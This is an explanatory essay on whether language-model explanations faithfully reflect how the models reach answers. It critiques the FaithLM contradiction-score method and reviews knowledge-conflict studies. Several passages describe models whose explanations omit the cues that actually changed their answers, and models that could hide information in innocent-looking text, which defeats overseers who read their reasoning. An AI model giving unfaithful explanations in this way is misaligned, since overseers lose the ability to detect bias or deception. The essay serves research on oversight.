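# When optimizing explanations for influence produces persuasion rather than faithfulness

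## Explanations, reasons and influence

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It answers questions this way, and it uses the same process to explain its answers when asked. The explanations are usually fluent and read much like a person's account of their own thinking. Users rely on them to find faults in a model's behaviour and to decide whether to trust its answers. Both uses assume that the explanation has something to do with how the model reached the answer. Researchers in explainable AI, which studies why automated systems produce their outputs, are investigating whether it does.

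An explanation can shape the model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer. Reasoning that comes first is usually called *chain of thought*, and the model predicts its answer from the question and that reasoning. An explanation that comes after the answer is called *post hoc*, and the model generates it from the question and the finished answer.

A post-hoc explanation also need not draw on whatever produced the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, describes it as a separate computation that could construct a likely story from the answer alone. Before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, Eftekharizadeh inserted a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three of the study's four models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often than they did without the sentence. The explanations credited the expert in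 at most 1.8 percent of items for three of the models and in 6.4 percent for the fourth. A reader who had only the explanations would not have learned what changed the answers, although the computation that produced the explanations may have used the cue without naming it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Plausibility*, which some earlier authors called "persuasiveness", is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. Training can easily improve one without the other. A system trained to imitate human-written explanations will learn to sound like people, but it won't necessarily describe the model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example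 of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model arrived at it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

Human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a rater who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness is not a reliable measure either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the input words that mattered to the model, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would not show what the model relied on.

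Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as binary. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so someone can always find an input on which it is unfaithful. It is more practical to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

The literature also uses "faithful" in a second sense. *QED* (2020), a paper on question answering, applies the word to explanations that stand in a causal relation to the prediction, so that changing the explanation changes the output. This definition concerns the text's effects, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg's concerns its accuracy. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separated the two senses, and *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) stated the difference concisely. Reasoning text has causal faithfulness if the answer depended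 on it, and explanatory faithfulness, for which "descriptive" is perhaps the clearer word, if it reflects how the model decided. Only text written before the answer can be causally faithful, but a post-hoc explanation can still be descriptively faithful.

An explanation can be causally faithful without being descriptively faithful. Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out that a model under optimization pressure might come to use words in ways that people do not, and might even hide information in innocent-looking sentences. Its answer would then depend heavily on a text that misinforms anyone who reads it in the ordinary sense. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) finds the same gap in a related technique, in which one system describes a model's internal state in words and another reconstructs the state from those words. A sentence in such a description is rewarded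 for how it changes the reconstruction, whether or not the sentence is true.

Descriptive faithfulness can also be defined quantitatively. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton and colleagues assign two numbers to each concept in a question, such as a patient's age. The first is the concept's actual effect on the model's answer. The second is the effect implied by the model's explanations, which depends on how likely an explanation is to say the concept influenced the answer. Explanations are faithful to the extent that the two sets of numbers match, and averaging over questions gives a score for the dataset. This definition does not depend on how an explanation would affect the model if someone fed it back.

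### Reasons and influence

A juror votes to convict because the defendant's fingerprint was on the safe. Nobody at the trial mentioned where the defendant had been that night, and the juror didn't think about it. But if a witness had falsely testified that the defendant was abroad, the juror would have voted to acquit.

The fingerprint is the juror's *operative reason*, a consideration that helped produce the decision. The alibi report has *influence*, meaning that it would change the decision if the juror learned of it, but it played no part in the actual verdict. Suppose a friend explains the verdict by saying "he had no alibi". The explanation sounds right, and the juror would change the verdict if told that the defendant had an alibi, but the lack of an alibi is not why the juror convicted.

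The missing alibi was a precondition of the verdict only in the weak sense that an alibi could have stopped it. The same is true of the absence of a confession from somebody else, or of a video showing another burglar at the safe, and the list has no obvious end. Someone who asks why the juror convicted wants a much narrower answer.

Both terms also apply to language models. A model's operative reason is any consideration that helped produce its answer, such as a fact in the prompt or something it learned in training. Influence is how much the output changes when someone gives the model a statement or its contrary. Neither term implies that a model deliberates as a juror does, and an operative reason need not be a good one. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, for example, the supposed expert's opinion was an operative reason for many wrong answers.

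A model's answer alone does not reveal the reason for it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, illustrate this by altering what models treat as fact. In their example, one version of a model is altered to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer "No". The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" would be faithful from the first version but unfaithful from the second.

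Philosophers of action draw a similar distinction. In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Donald Davidson observed that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of someone who sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person may act on only one of them. Both reasons favour hoovering, so listing them cannot show which one the person acted on. Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. The alibi report is further removed from the action than the hooverer's unused reason, since the juror never had the reason reported.

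Davidson's theory as a whole remains in dispute. He held that reasons are mental states, which is now a minority view, but the distinction between having a reason and acting for it does not depend on that. He also recognised that a reason can cause a movement without the person acting for that reason. Speaks (2004), in lecture notes on Davidson's paper, recounts Davidson's later example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, but he does not let go intentionally. Similarly, a sentence may change a model's answer without serving as a reason for it.

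### Two ways to check an explanation

An *intervention* changes the model's input and records what happens to the answer. Atanasova and colleagues introduced a version in 2023 in which the experimenter inserts a word into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. In one example from Siegel and colleagues (2025), a model read a text about an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and judged whether the man is outdoors. It gave a probability of 99.8 percent to the answer that the text doesn't settle the question. After the experimenters inserted "grayish" before "building", it gave 93.8 percent to the answer that he is outdoors, and its explanation said that sweeping the ground implies this, without mentioning "grayish". A model could pass this test by repeating the entire question as its explanation, so Siegel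 and colleagues (2024) instead measured whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little influence. They calculated the correlation between whether an explanation mentions a word and how much that word shifts the model's answer probabilities, with zero meaning no relationship. When the largest Llama 2 model explained its answers after giving them, the correlation was 0.41 on a task like the one about the sweeping man but only 0.08 on common-sense questions, where the explanations mentioned inserted words whether or not they mattered. In all these tests the inserted word is part of the input that the model answers and then explains, so it is fair to criticize an explanation for omitting it. Text that an experimenter adds only after the answer is more like the alibi report.

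The other check, *simulatability*, measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, and the model gives them different diagnoses, so a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should mention age. A second model sees the first patient, the diagnosis and the description of the second patient, then predicts the first model's diagnosis of the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy over many such pairs, divided by the largest possible gain. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they did not help, and a negative score means that they misled. Because the score depends on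 how well an observer predicts the model's answers, an explanation gets no credit merely for changing them. An explanation can still score well if it tracks the model's behaviour without describing how the model works inside.

### Why overseers want faithful explanations

Much of the interest in faithfulness comes from people who want to supervise capable AI systems. If explanations are faithful, an overseer can scan them for things like racial bias, deception or attempts to gain power, as Siegel and colleagues (2024) propose. An overseer who reads a model's chain of thought can in principle step in before the model acts. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) warns that if the reasoning is unfaithful, the overseer is "reading a story while the actual computation runs elsewhere".

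Ordinary tasks may make this seem more effective than it would be. Siegel and colleagues (2025) observe that when a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, the explanation a person would find most plausible may also be correct. The model could give that explanation without describing its own process. But oversight is meant for cases in which a model reaches its answer in a way that people would not approve of, and in those cases a plausible explanation and a faithful one are likely to differ.

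An overseer who distrusts a model's own account of its reasons might prefer to search for them from outside. One kind of method looks for a statement whose contradiction, when added to the prompt, changes the model's answer. Does this search find the reasons the model used, or only statements that are good at changing its answer?

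## How a search by contradiction works

The best-developed method of this kind is FaithLM, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that if an explanation is faithful, contradicting it should shift the model's answer, so an experimenter can test faithfulness by intervening. FaithLM uses this idea both to score explanations and to search for higher-scoring ones. One language model, the *target model*, answers a question, and a second, the *explainer*, proposes reasons for the answer.

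In many older methods, the experimenter removes or masks part of the input and concludes that the part mattered if the answer changes. This *removal test* can handle anything in the input, but language models also rely on facts they learned in training, and their explanations often cite these. The experimenter can't delete such a fact if the question doesn't contain it. FaithLM instead adds a sentence asserting the opposite of the explanation, the *contrary statement*, to the target model's prompt and asks the question again.

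### Scoring an explanation

Suppose someone asks a model whether a magnet will pick up a paperclip or a rubber band, and the model answers "the paperclip". The explainer proposes that the model chose the paperclip because magnets attract steel. The question doesn't mention steel, so an experimenter can't test this explanation by deleting that fact from the prompt. Deleting "magnet" would change the question without showing whether the fact about steel mattered. But the experimenter can add "Magnets do not attract steel" to the prompt and see whether the model still chooses the paperclip.

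The *contradiction score*, which Chuang and colleagues call "fidelity" or the "contrary-hint score", is

S(E) = f(X) − f(X | ¬E)

X is the original question, E is the explanation and ¬E is the contrary statement. One can read f(X) as the probability that the target model gives its original answer, and f(X | ¬E) as that probability when the contrary statement is in the prompt. If the model chooses the paperclip with probability 0.9 at first and 0.2 after reading that magnets do not attract steel, the explanation scores 0.7. Suppose the explanation had instead been that the model chose the paperclip because paperclips are small. Reading "Paperclips are large" might lower the probability only to 0.88, for a score of 0.02.

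In their experiments, Chuang and colleagues counted changed answers, or *flips*. An explanation scores 1 on a trial if the contrary statement changes the answer and 0 if it does not. The average score over many questions is the proportion of answers that flipped.

A language model also writes the contrary statement. Its prompt contains the explanation and a request for a sentence with the opposite meaning, but not the question or the answer choices. Leaving these out is a sensible precaution, since a model given the choices could argue for a different one. But the precaution is incomplete because the explanation often mentions the answer.

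The score applies to the explanation as a whole. If the explainer writes that paperclips contain steel and magnets attract steel, the contrary statement might deny either claim or both, so a flip would not show which claim caused it.

At its best, the score can separate explanations that sound equally good, which nobody could do by reading the explanations alone. In Zaman and Srivastava's example, one altered model treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital, so both deny that it is Paris. A statement that Berlin is not the capital could weaken that denial in the first model, but it gives the second no reason to change. An explanation that cites Berlin would then score higher for the first model, which it correctly describes, than for the second.

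The published paper also claims on theoretical grounds that the score is a "sound and discriminative estimator of faithfulness". In ordinary usage, a sound score would not reward unfaithful explanations, and a discriminative score would separate more faithful explanations from less faithful ones. How much this result establishes depends on how faithfulness is defined. Chuang and colleagues define it formally by the shift that follows a contradiction, so a score that measures the shift is naturally a good guide to faithfulness in that sense. The score is a guide to the reasons the model used only if contradicting something the model did not use would leave its answer unchanged.

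*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) also scores explanations by whether the model's answer flips, using a test adapted from a 2024 paper by Madsen and colleagues. The model first answers a question with its own explanation in the prompt as a supporting paragraph. It then minimally edits the explanation to justify a different answer. In a new session, the model answers the question again with the edited explanation in place of the original. If it switches to the intended answer, the test classes the original explanation as faithful, and otherwise as unfaithful.

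The two tests differ in when the explanation enters the prompt. In the adapted test, the prompt already contains the explanation when the model gives its first answer, so a switch is evidence that this answer depended on the explanation. It is weaker evidence about how the model would have answered without the explanation. FaithLM's target model gives its answer with no explanation in the prompt and receives the contrary statement afterwards.

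### Searching for a better explanation

An explainer's first guess may be wrong or too vague to contradict, so FaithLM gives it more attempts. For each question, the search runs as follows:

1. The target model answers the question.
2. The explainer reads the question and the answer, and writes an explanation.
3. A language model turns the explanation into a contrary statement.
4. The target model answers the question again with the contrary statement in its prompt, and FaithLM calculates the score.
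5. If the answer has flipped, the search stops and returns the explanation. If not, FaithLM adds the explanation and its score to a list, and the explainer reads the list and writes a new explanation.

The search has a step limit, which Chuang and colleagues set at 20. It doesn't require access to the inside of either model, so it can be used to explain a commercial model that outsiders can reach only by sending it text. It also doesn't change either model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

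Under the initial instructions, the explainer must give objective reasons for the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, and must not answer the question itself. These instructions are right if the aim is to explain the model, because a model's mistakes have reasons too.

From the second attempt on, the instructions include earlier explanations with their scores and ask for one that scores higher. The preprint illustrates this with a target model that chose "farmland" in a question about apple trees. One explanation, that apple trees are probably abundant in farmland, scores 0, while another, that apple trees need open space and fertile soil, scores 1. The second is more informative, since the first does little more than repeat the answer. If the search regularly made this kind of improvement, it would be useful even to someone who doubted that the score measures faithfulness.

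The instructions describe the score to the explainer as a measure of how well the text relates to the question and answer as an explanation. They don't mention that the score depends on whether contradicting the text changes the target model's answer, so the explainer isn't asked to write text that has this effect. That makes deliberate gaming less likely, but the loop still returns an explanation because contradicting it changed the answer.

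The search works better when the explainer varies its proposals. Chuang and colleagues tested two settings that control how randomly a model chooses words, and the explainer did worse when they set these low. They used 0.9 for both. The target model's answers were also somewhat random, with a temperature (one of the two settings) of 0.7 on two datasets and 0.5 on the third. At such settings, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some flips may be due to chance rather than the contrary statement. Asking the original question several times would show how common these flips are.

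### Searching for a better prompt

FaithLM's second loop improves the "trigger prompt", Chuang and colleagues' term for the instructions that elicit explanations. It starts with a human-written prompt. The explainer uses it to write explanations for a sample of questions, and the prompt's score is the average of FaithLM's scores for those explanations. The explainer then reads the earlier prompts with their scores and writes a new one meant to score higher. This time, the explainer is told that the score is the rate at which answers flip.

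The preprint gives the sample size as 15 questions in one place and 30 in others, and the search length as 50 or 100 rounds. In its illustration, a short request for objective explanations of the model's answers scores 0.21. A later prompt, which asks only for the key reasoning or assumptions that probably led the model to its response, scores 0.53.

The search can drift away from the original request. A prompt it produced for the COPA dataset still asks what led the model to its response, but one it produced for the ECQA dataset begins "Explain your reasoning clearly and impartially" and tells the explainer to rely only on the factual inputs. Taken literally, this is a request for the explainer's own reasoning about the question, and it no longer mentions the target model. The ECQA prompt also contains a remark by the explainer about how it had tried to shorten the instructions, which the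 search evidently kept. A prompt can score well without asking about the target model, as long as it produces explanations whose contradictions change that model's answers.

The improved prompts also outperformed human-written ones on datasets that the search had not used. Chuang and colleagues applied a prompt from ECQA to Social-IQA, another set of common-sense questions, and one from COPA to XCOPA, which also tests causal reasoning. The search had therefore found a way of writing explanations that works beyond the questions it was run on. We would expect this transfer whether the prompts elicit more accurate accounts of the target model or clear factual claims that are easy to contradict.

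### The experiments

In the preprint, Chuang and colleagues tested FaithLM on three main datasets:

- ECQA consists of common-sense questions with several possible answers, together with explanations written by people. To save money, they used the first 500 questions.
- TriviaQA-Long has 300 trivia questions, each with documents that contain evidence for the answer.
- COPA, in its balanced version, has 500 questions about cause and effect. Each gives a premise, such as "I drilled a hole in the wall", and asks which of two alternatives is its more likely cause or effect.

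The target models in the main experiments were Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, two small models with public weights. The explainers were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both larger commercial models. The explainer model also wrote the contrary statements. All four models date from 2023 and are far less capable than current ones.

Chuang and colleagues compared FaithLM with two simpler ways of getting an explanation. In SelfExp, a model is asked for an explanation and writes one in a single attempt. The other method, which they call "self-consistency", uses the model's chain of thought as the explanation. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

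FaithLM's scores rose during the search and were well above those of both alternatives after 20 steps on all three datasets. By then the curves had levelled off. The pattern was similar across pairings of explainer and target model. The second loop's curves also rose, though less steadily. Its prompts produced higher-scoring explanations than the human-written prompt, whether or not the first loop then refined the explanations.

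The preprint gives exact figures for a fourth dataset, MedMCQA, which consists of medical exam questions.

| Source of explanation | Contradiction score on MedMCQA |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought ("self-consistency") | 0.4715 |
| Single request (SelfExp) | 0.6956 |
| FaithLM | 0.9565 |

Contradicting FaithLM's explanations changed the answer about 96 percent of the time. This is a large improvement and shows that the search works as designed. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because FaithLM was optimizing the same score used in the comparison. FaithLM also had up to 20 scored attempts per question, while SelfExp had one. A fairer comparison would give SelfExp 20 independent attempts and keep the best. This would show how much FaithLM gains from learning from earlier scores and how much from trying more often.

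In the middle row, contradicting an ordinary, unoptimized explanation already changed about 70 percent of the answers. This score could mean either that most first attempts cited something the model had relied on, or that the model readily changed its answer when the prompt disagreed with it.

### Checking the contrary statements

The score depends on the quality of the contrary statements, because the target model's response to an irrelevant statement reveals little about the explanation. Chuang and colleagues therefore randomly sampled 100 instances from ECQA and COPA and used automatic classifiers to check whether each contrary statement meant the opposite of its explanation. Two of the classifiers, RoBERTa-Large and XLNet-Large, are trained to identify whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is unrelated to another. They classified up to 86 percent of the statements on ECQA and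 up to 82 percent on COPA as opposite in meaning.

These are fairly good results for an automatic procedure, but at least 14 percent of the ECQA statements and 18 percent of the COPA statements were not classified as opposites. Some of these may be mistakes by the classifiers. Chuang and colleagues also report that explanations from SelfExp were more likely to lead to irrelevant contrary statements. Part of FaithLM's advantage may therefore come from explanations that are easier to negate. A faithful explanation can be hard to contradict in a sentence if it is vague.

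A statement can also contradict an explanation and still test it poorly. One ECQA question asks what a child felt after testing electricity, and the target model wrongly chose "cause fire" over "shock". The explainer suggested that the model had associated testing electricity with starting a fire and had failed to understand that direct contact can give a shock. The contrary statement was that the model had correctly predicted that testing electricity would not cause a fire, and had understood that contact can cause a shock. This contradicts the explanation, but it also reveals the right answer. If the target model then switched to "shock", the explanation would score 1, even though a hint unrelated to the explanation could have caused the same switch.

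Another question asks where to put coins that you want to bring with you, and the target model correctly chose "purse". The explanation was that people often carry purses, which have compartments for small items. The contrary statement was that a purse is not a good place for coins "if you don't want to bring them with you", because purses are for other things. This statement reverses the condition in the question and never denies that people carry purses. Most of its force probably comes from its opening words, which reject the model's answer.

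These two cases show that classifying statements as opposites is not enough. Chuang and colleagues chose them to show that the procedure works, so they are not evidence of how often such problems occur. A better check would also determine whether the contrary statement names another answer, whether it rejects the original answer directly, and which of the explanation's claims it denies.

### Agreement with human explanations

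For evidence beyond the contradiction score, Chuang and colleagues compared FaithLM's explanations with the human-written ones in ECQA. They used GPT-3.5 and the same two classifiers to judge whether each pair had similar content. FaithLM's explanations matched the human ones more often than those from the two simpler methods. The published abstract repeats this result, stating that FaithLM's explanations agree with human rationales better than strong baselines do.

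The search optimizes for text that affects the model, not for similarity to human explanations, so it could have produced strange sentences that no person would recognize as reasons. This result is evidence that it did not. FaithLM's explanations are readable and usually relevant, at least on questions like these.

The comparison cannot show that they are faithful, though. The people who wrote the ECQA explanations were explaining why the correct answer is correct, and they had no way of knowing why Vicuna or Phi-2 would choose a particular option. An explanation that resembles theirs is a good justification of the answer, which makes it plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. It would also be faithful if the target model reached the answer the way a person would, but the comparison does not test whether it did.

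The problem is clearest when the target model is wrong. The preprint includes a second version of the coin question, in which the target model chose "desk". The explainer suggested that desks often have drawers where people can store coins for a while, but added that a purse is the most practical choice for carrying coins when leaving. The remark about purses is good advice, but it doesn't help explain why the model chose "desk". It could still score well in a comparison with human explanations, because it probably resembles what a person would write to justify the correct answer. An accurate account of the mistake might look nothing like the human explanation.

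Separating the questions the target model got right from those it got wrong would help. If the model answered wrongly, an explanation that closely matches a justification of the right answer would be a warning sign. Even when the model answered correctly, a match would not show whether it had used the reason a person would give.

The grading was also fairly lenient, at least when GPT-3.5 did it. The preprint's grading prompt defines its three categories as relevant contents, irrelevant contents and, apparently by mistake, irrelevant contents again. An explanation could therefore be put in the top category for being about the right subject, even if it did not give the same reason as the human explanation. GPT-3.5 also wrote some of the explanations, so in some experiments it may have been grading its own writing. The two classifiers do not have this second problem.

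### What the explainer can learn about the target model

Even with perfect contrary statements, the explainer would have little evidence about how the target model reached its answer. It receives one question, one answer, and a list of earlier explanations with their scores, but not the target model's internal activity or its answers to related questions. Each attempt shows only whether a particular contradiction influenced the target model.

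This gives the explainer limited information. In the magnet question, two target models might both choose the paperclip for different reasons. One relies on the fact that magnets attract steel, while the other associates "magnet" with "paperclip" because the words often appeared together in its training text. When the prompt says that magnets do not attract steel, both might switch to the rubber band, because a model can act on a statement in its prompt even if the subject played no part in its first answer. The explainer would then have the same question, answer and score for both models, and so no basis for explaining them differently, even though the explanation about steel would be faithful only for the first.

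Some of the real reasons for a model's answer may be almost impossible for the search to find. A third model, for example, might choose the paperclip because it comes first in the list of options. An explainer that guessed this would be right, and its explanation would be what an overseer wants to know. The contrary statement might be "The model did not choose the paperclip because it came first." That statement contains no information about magnets and might well leave the target model's answer unchanged, in which case the correct explanation would score 0. The search would then move on to other explanations, and it could end with one about steel if contradicting it happened to flip the answer.

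The contrary statement has to work as evidence for the target model. That is easy when the explanation makes a claim about the world, such as what magnets attract, but difficult when it makes a claim about a model's habits. The ECQA case about electricity is an exception. The explanation was about the model's misunderstanding, but its contradiction included information about shocks and fires, which was enough to favour a different answer.

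An outside explainer may also lack information that the target model has about itself. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations help an observer predict its behaviour more than another model's explanations do, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outsider cannot easily reconstruct from questions and answers. FaithLM's main experiments used outside explainers that were more capable than the target models but had no such knowledge of them.

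The target model can be its own explainer, as in the preprint's example where GPT-3.5 filled both roles on trivia questions. Using the same model might give the search a better starting point. But if the first explanation is accurate and contradicting it does not change the answer, FaithLM will give it a low score and prompt for a different one.

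## Why a changed answer does not establish a reason

The FaithLM preprint illustrates its score with the question of whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The target model answers "no", and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. When the prompt also contains the contrary statement, that similar poles pull each other closer, the model answers "yes". Chuang and colleagues conclude that the explanation is faithful to the original answer.

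One can set out the argument for this conclusion in three steps:

1. The contrary statement changes only the point at issue and leaves everything else that bears on the answer as it was.
2. The model would not follow the contrary statement unless it had relied on that point in its first answer.
3. So a flip shows that the point was an operative reason for the first answer.

The third step follows from the first two, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises.

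Chuang and colleagues defend the method by comparing it to the removal test, arguing that the contrary statement replaces the crucial information in the explanation with its opposite. But a removal test takes something away from the model, while a contrary statement adds a new claim and leaves intact the question and everything the model learned in training. In the magnet example, the new claim practically gives the answer, so even a model that had learned nothing about magnets and answered "no" by chance would probably switch to "yes".

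### An invented loan decision

The case and the numbers in this example are invented. A bank's model reads an application form that gives the applicant's postcode and income, among other things, and approves the loan with probability 0.90. Its operative reason is the postcode. An overseer would want to know that, because a postcode can stand in for race. An experimenter tries four changes to the prompt, one at a time:

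| Change to the prompt | Probability of approval | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Add "The applicant's income is unstable" | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Add "The applicant does not live in that postcode" | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Delete the postcode | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Delete the income | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Suppose the explainer first gives the postcode as the reason for the approval, which is correct. The contrary statement does not change the approval, so the explanation scores 0.05 and FaithLM prompts the explainer for a better one. The explainer then gives the applicant's stable income as the reason. Contradicting this changes the approval to a refusal, so the explanation scores 0.70 and the search stops and returns income. The bank receives a respectable explanation that does not mention the postcode.

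Such numbers could arise because the form still shows the postcode, so the model may treat the sentence denying it as a mistake. The sentence about income conflicts less with the form, which gives an amount but does not mention stability, and it adds information that any lender would care about. The deletions show a different pattern, since removing the income figure barely affects approval but removing the postcode usually makes the model refuse the loan.

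The model would have refused an applicant whose income was unstable, but that doesn't make stable income a reason for the approval. The approval depended on it only as the juror's verdict depended on the missing alibi. The model would also have refused an applicant with a conviction for fraud, and if every such condition counts as a reason, the overseer can't tell which consideration the model used.

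The defender might also object, correctly, that changing the postcode on the form would have been a better test of it. But that means editing the input, and the contradiction score exists for explanations that cite facts the input does not contain.

### How readily models follow a contradiction

The second premise fails in the loan example, because the model follows a statement about income even though it had not relied on income. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. A changed answer is evidence that the model used a point only to the extent that answers change more often for points it used than for points it did not. Suppose contradicting a point changes the answer 98 percent of the time when the model used the point and 95 percent of the time when it did not. Someone who gave an explanation a 50 percent chance of being right should raise that to only 51 percent after seeing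 the answer change.

The closest evidence comes from research on *knowledge conflict*, in which a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. In early experiments, researchers swapped a name in a passage and found that models often kept their own answers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps were too clumsy to convince the models. In one of their examples, the edited passage calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. So they had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting a wrong or different answer.

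When given two passages that contradicted its answer and no other evidence, ChatGPT kept its answer in 3.7 percent of cases on PopQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4 did so in 8.9 percent of cases, and Vicuna-7B, which FaithLM's experiments also used as a target, in 1.7 percent. Models kept their answers much more often when the prompt included one passage supporting each answer; GPT-4 did so in 65 percent of cases. On StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require several steps of reasoning, Vicuna-7B kept its answer in 45 percent of cases even when both passages contradicted it.

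Recent models follow a single unopposed claim just as readily, at least on PopQA. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one sentence with a wrong answer before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent.

The five models in this study answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly without the added sentence, so their original answers often rested on little knowledge. But for most of them, whether the original answer was correct made little difference to how often they switched. In a variant whose prompt also restated the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 switched in 98 percent of cases whether that answer had been right or wrong. Llama 4 Maverick, however, switched in 83 percent of cases where it had been wrong and 57 percent where it had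 been right. A search for changed answers in that model would tend to find the points on which its knowledge was weakest.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, kept 86 advanced questions on psychology, economics and health that all five frontier models they tested answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Each model then read an encyclopedia-style passage supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted more than the others. They resisted best on FaithEval, an existing benchmark whose false claims are more obvious. Across all the datasets, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict, and models that mentioned one were much more likely to keep their own answer.

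A defender can fairly reply that these experiments contradict the answer itself. A model that names a film's director presumably relies on what it learned about who directed the film, which the added sentence denies. The second premise therefore predicts high rates of switching. The experiments don't measure how often models switch when the added sentence contradicts a point they never used.

A model's response to a contradiction depends heavily on things other than its knowledge. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed a sentence that contradicted its knowledge only 6 percent of the time, Claude 8 percent and Gemini 12 percent. Llama and DeepSeek V3 did so 51 and 71 percent of the time, respectively. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the contradicting sentence every time,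 even though their stored knowledge was the same.

The wording of the question can have as large an effect. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". With this wording, Qwen3-14B never preferred the capital it had learned in training. When the question was replaced with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", the model preferred the learned capital 95 percent of the time. The two wordings may trigger different computations, each with its own operative reasons. If so, the flip rate applies only to a particular phrasing, and an experimenter who adds a contrary statement has changed the phrasing too.

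Models are also more likely to accept a false statement when it is plausible. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues gave models practical writing tasks that relied on a false document. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Xie and colleagues checked 50 cases in which models had resisted a fluent passage, and found that most involved common-sense facts that are hard to override or passages that did not directly conflict. FaithLM mostly used common-sense questions. A model that chose the paperclip because magnets attract steel may reject a sentence that denies this, whereas "The applicant's income is unstable" is easy to accept.

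*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a paper on knowledge conflict, describes a "coherent persuasion score", which estimates how far a model's outputs shift in meaning when the prompt contains competing information. FaithLM uses the same sort of shift as its measure of fidelity.

### Reasons for the second answer

If the bank's model refuses the loan after being told that the applicant's income is unstable, the income was probably a reason for the refusal. It does not follow that income affected the earlier approval. The model gave the two answers to different prompts, and a consideration can decide the second answer without having played any part in the first.

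*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the two sets of reasons plainly differ. The experiment used DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B, three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each of the 50 requests was for a list on which one item almost always appeared. For example, Albert Einstein was on more than 99 percent of the lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

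They then inserted a thought at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continued as if the thought were its own. An "extreme" thought was that the model must avoid Einstein because he is human and it hates humans. A "plausible" one was that it should avoid him because pseudoscientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted his name. The expected items had appeared on over 99 percent of each model's lists before the insertion, but appeared on only 7 to 44 percent afterward.

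| Model | Lists with the expected item, extreme thought | Lists with the expected item, plausible thought | Explanations that disclosed the extreme thought | Explanations that disclosed the plausible thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The models' hatred of humans influenced their answers, but its absence was not why they had originally listed Einstein. The second premise would wrongly imply that they first included him because they did not hate humans.

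The comparison with FaithLM is inexact because the inserted thoughts directly told the model to leave out the item, while a contrary statement usually only makes a claim. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues found that the position of this kind of hint also mattered. The model attributed the omission to the user's request when the hint was in the user's message, and treated the hint as its own decision only when it was in the reasoning. FaithLM puts its contrary statements in the prompt, where a model can more easily recognise them as coming from somebody else.

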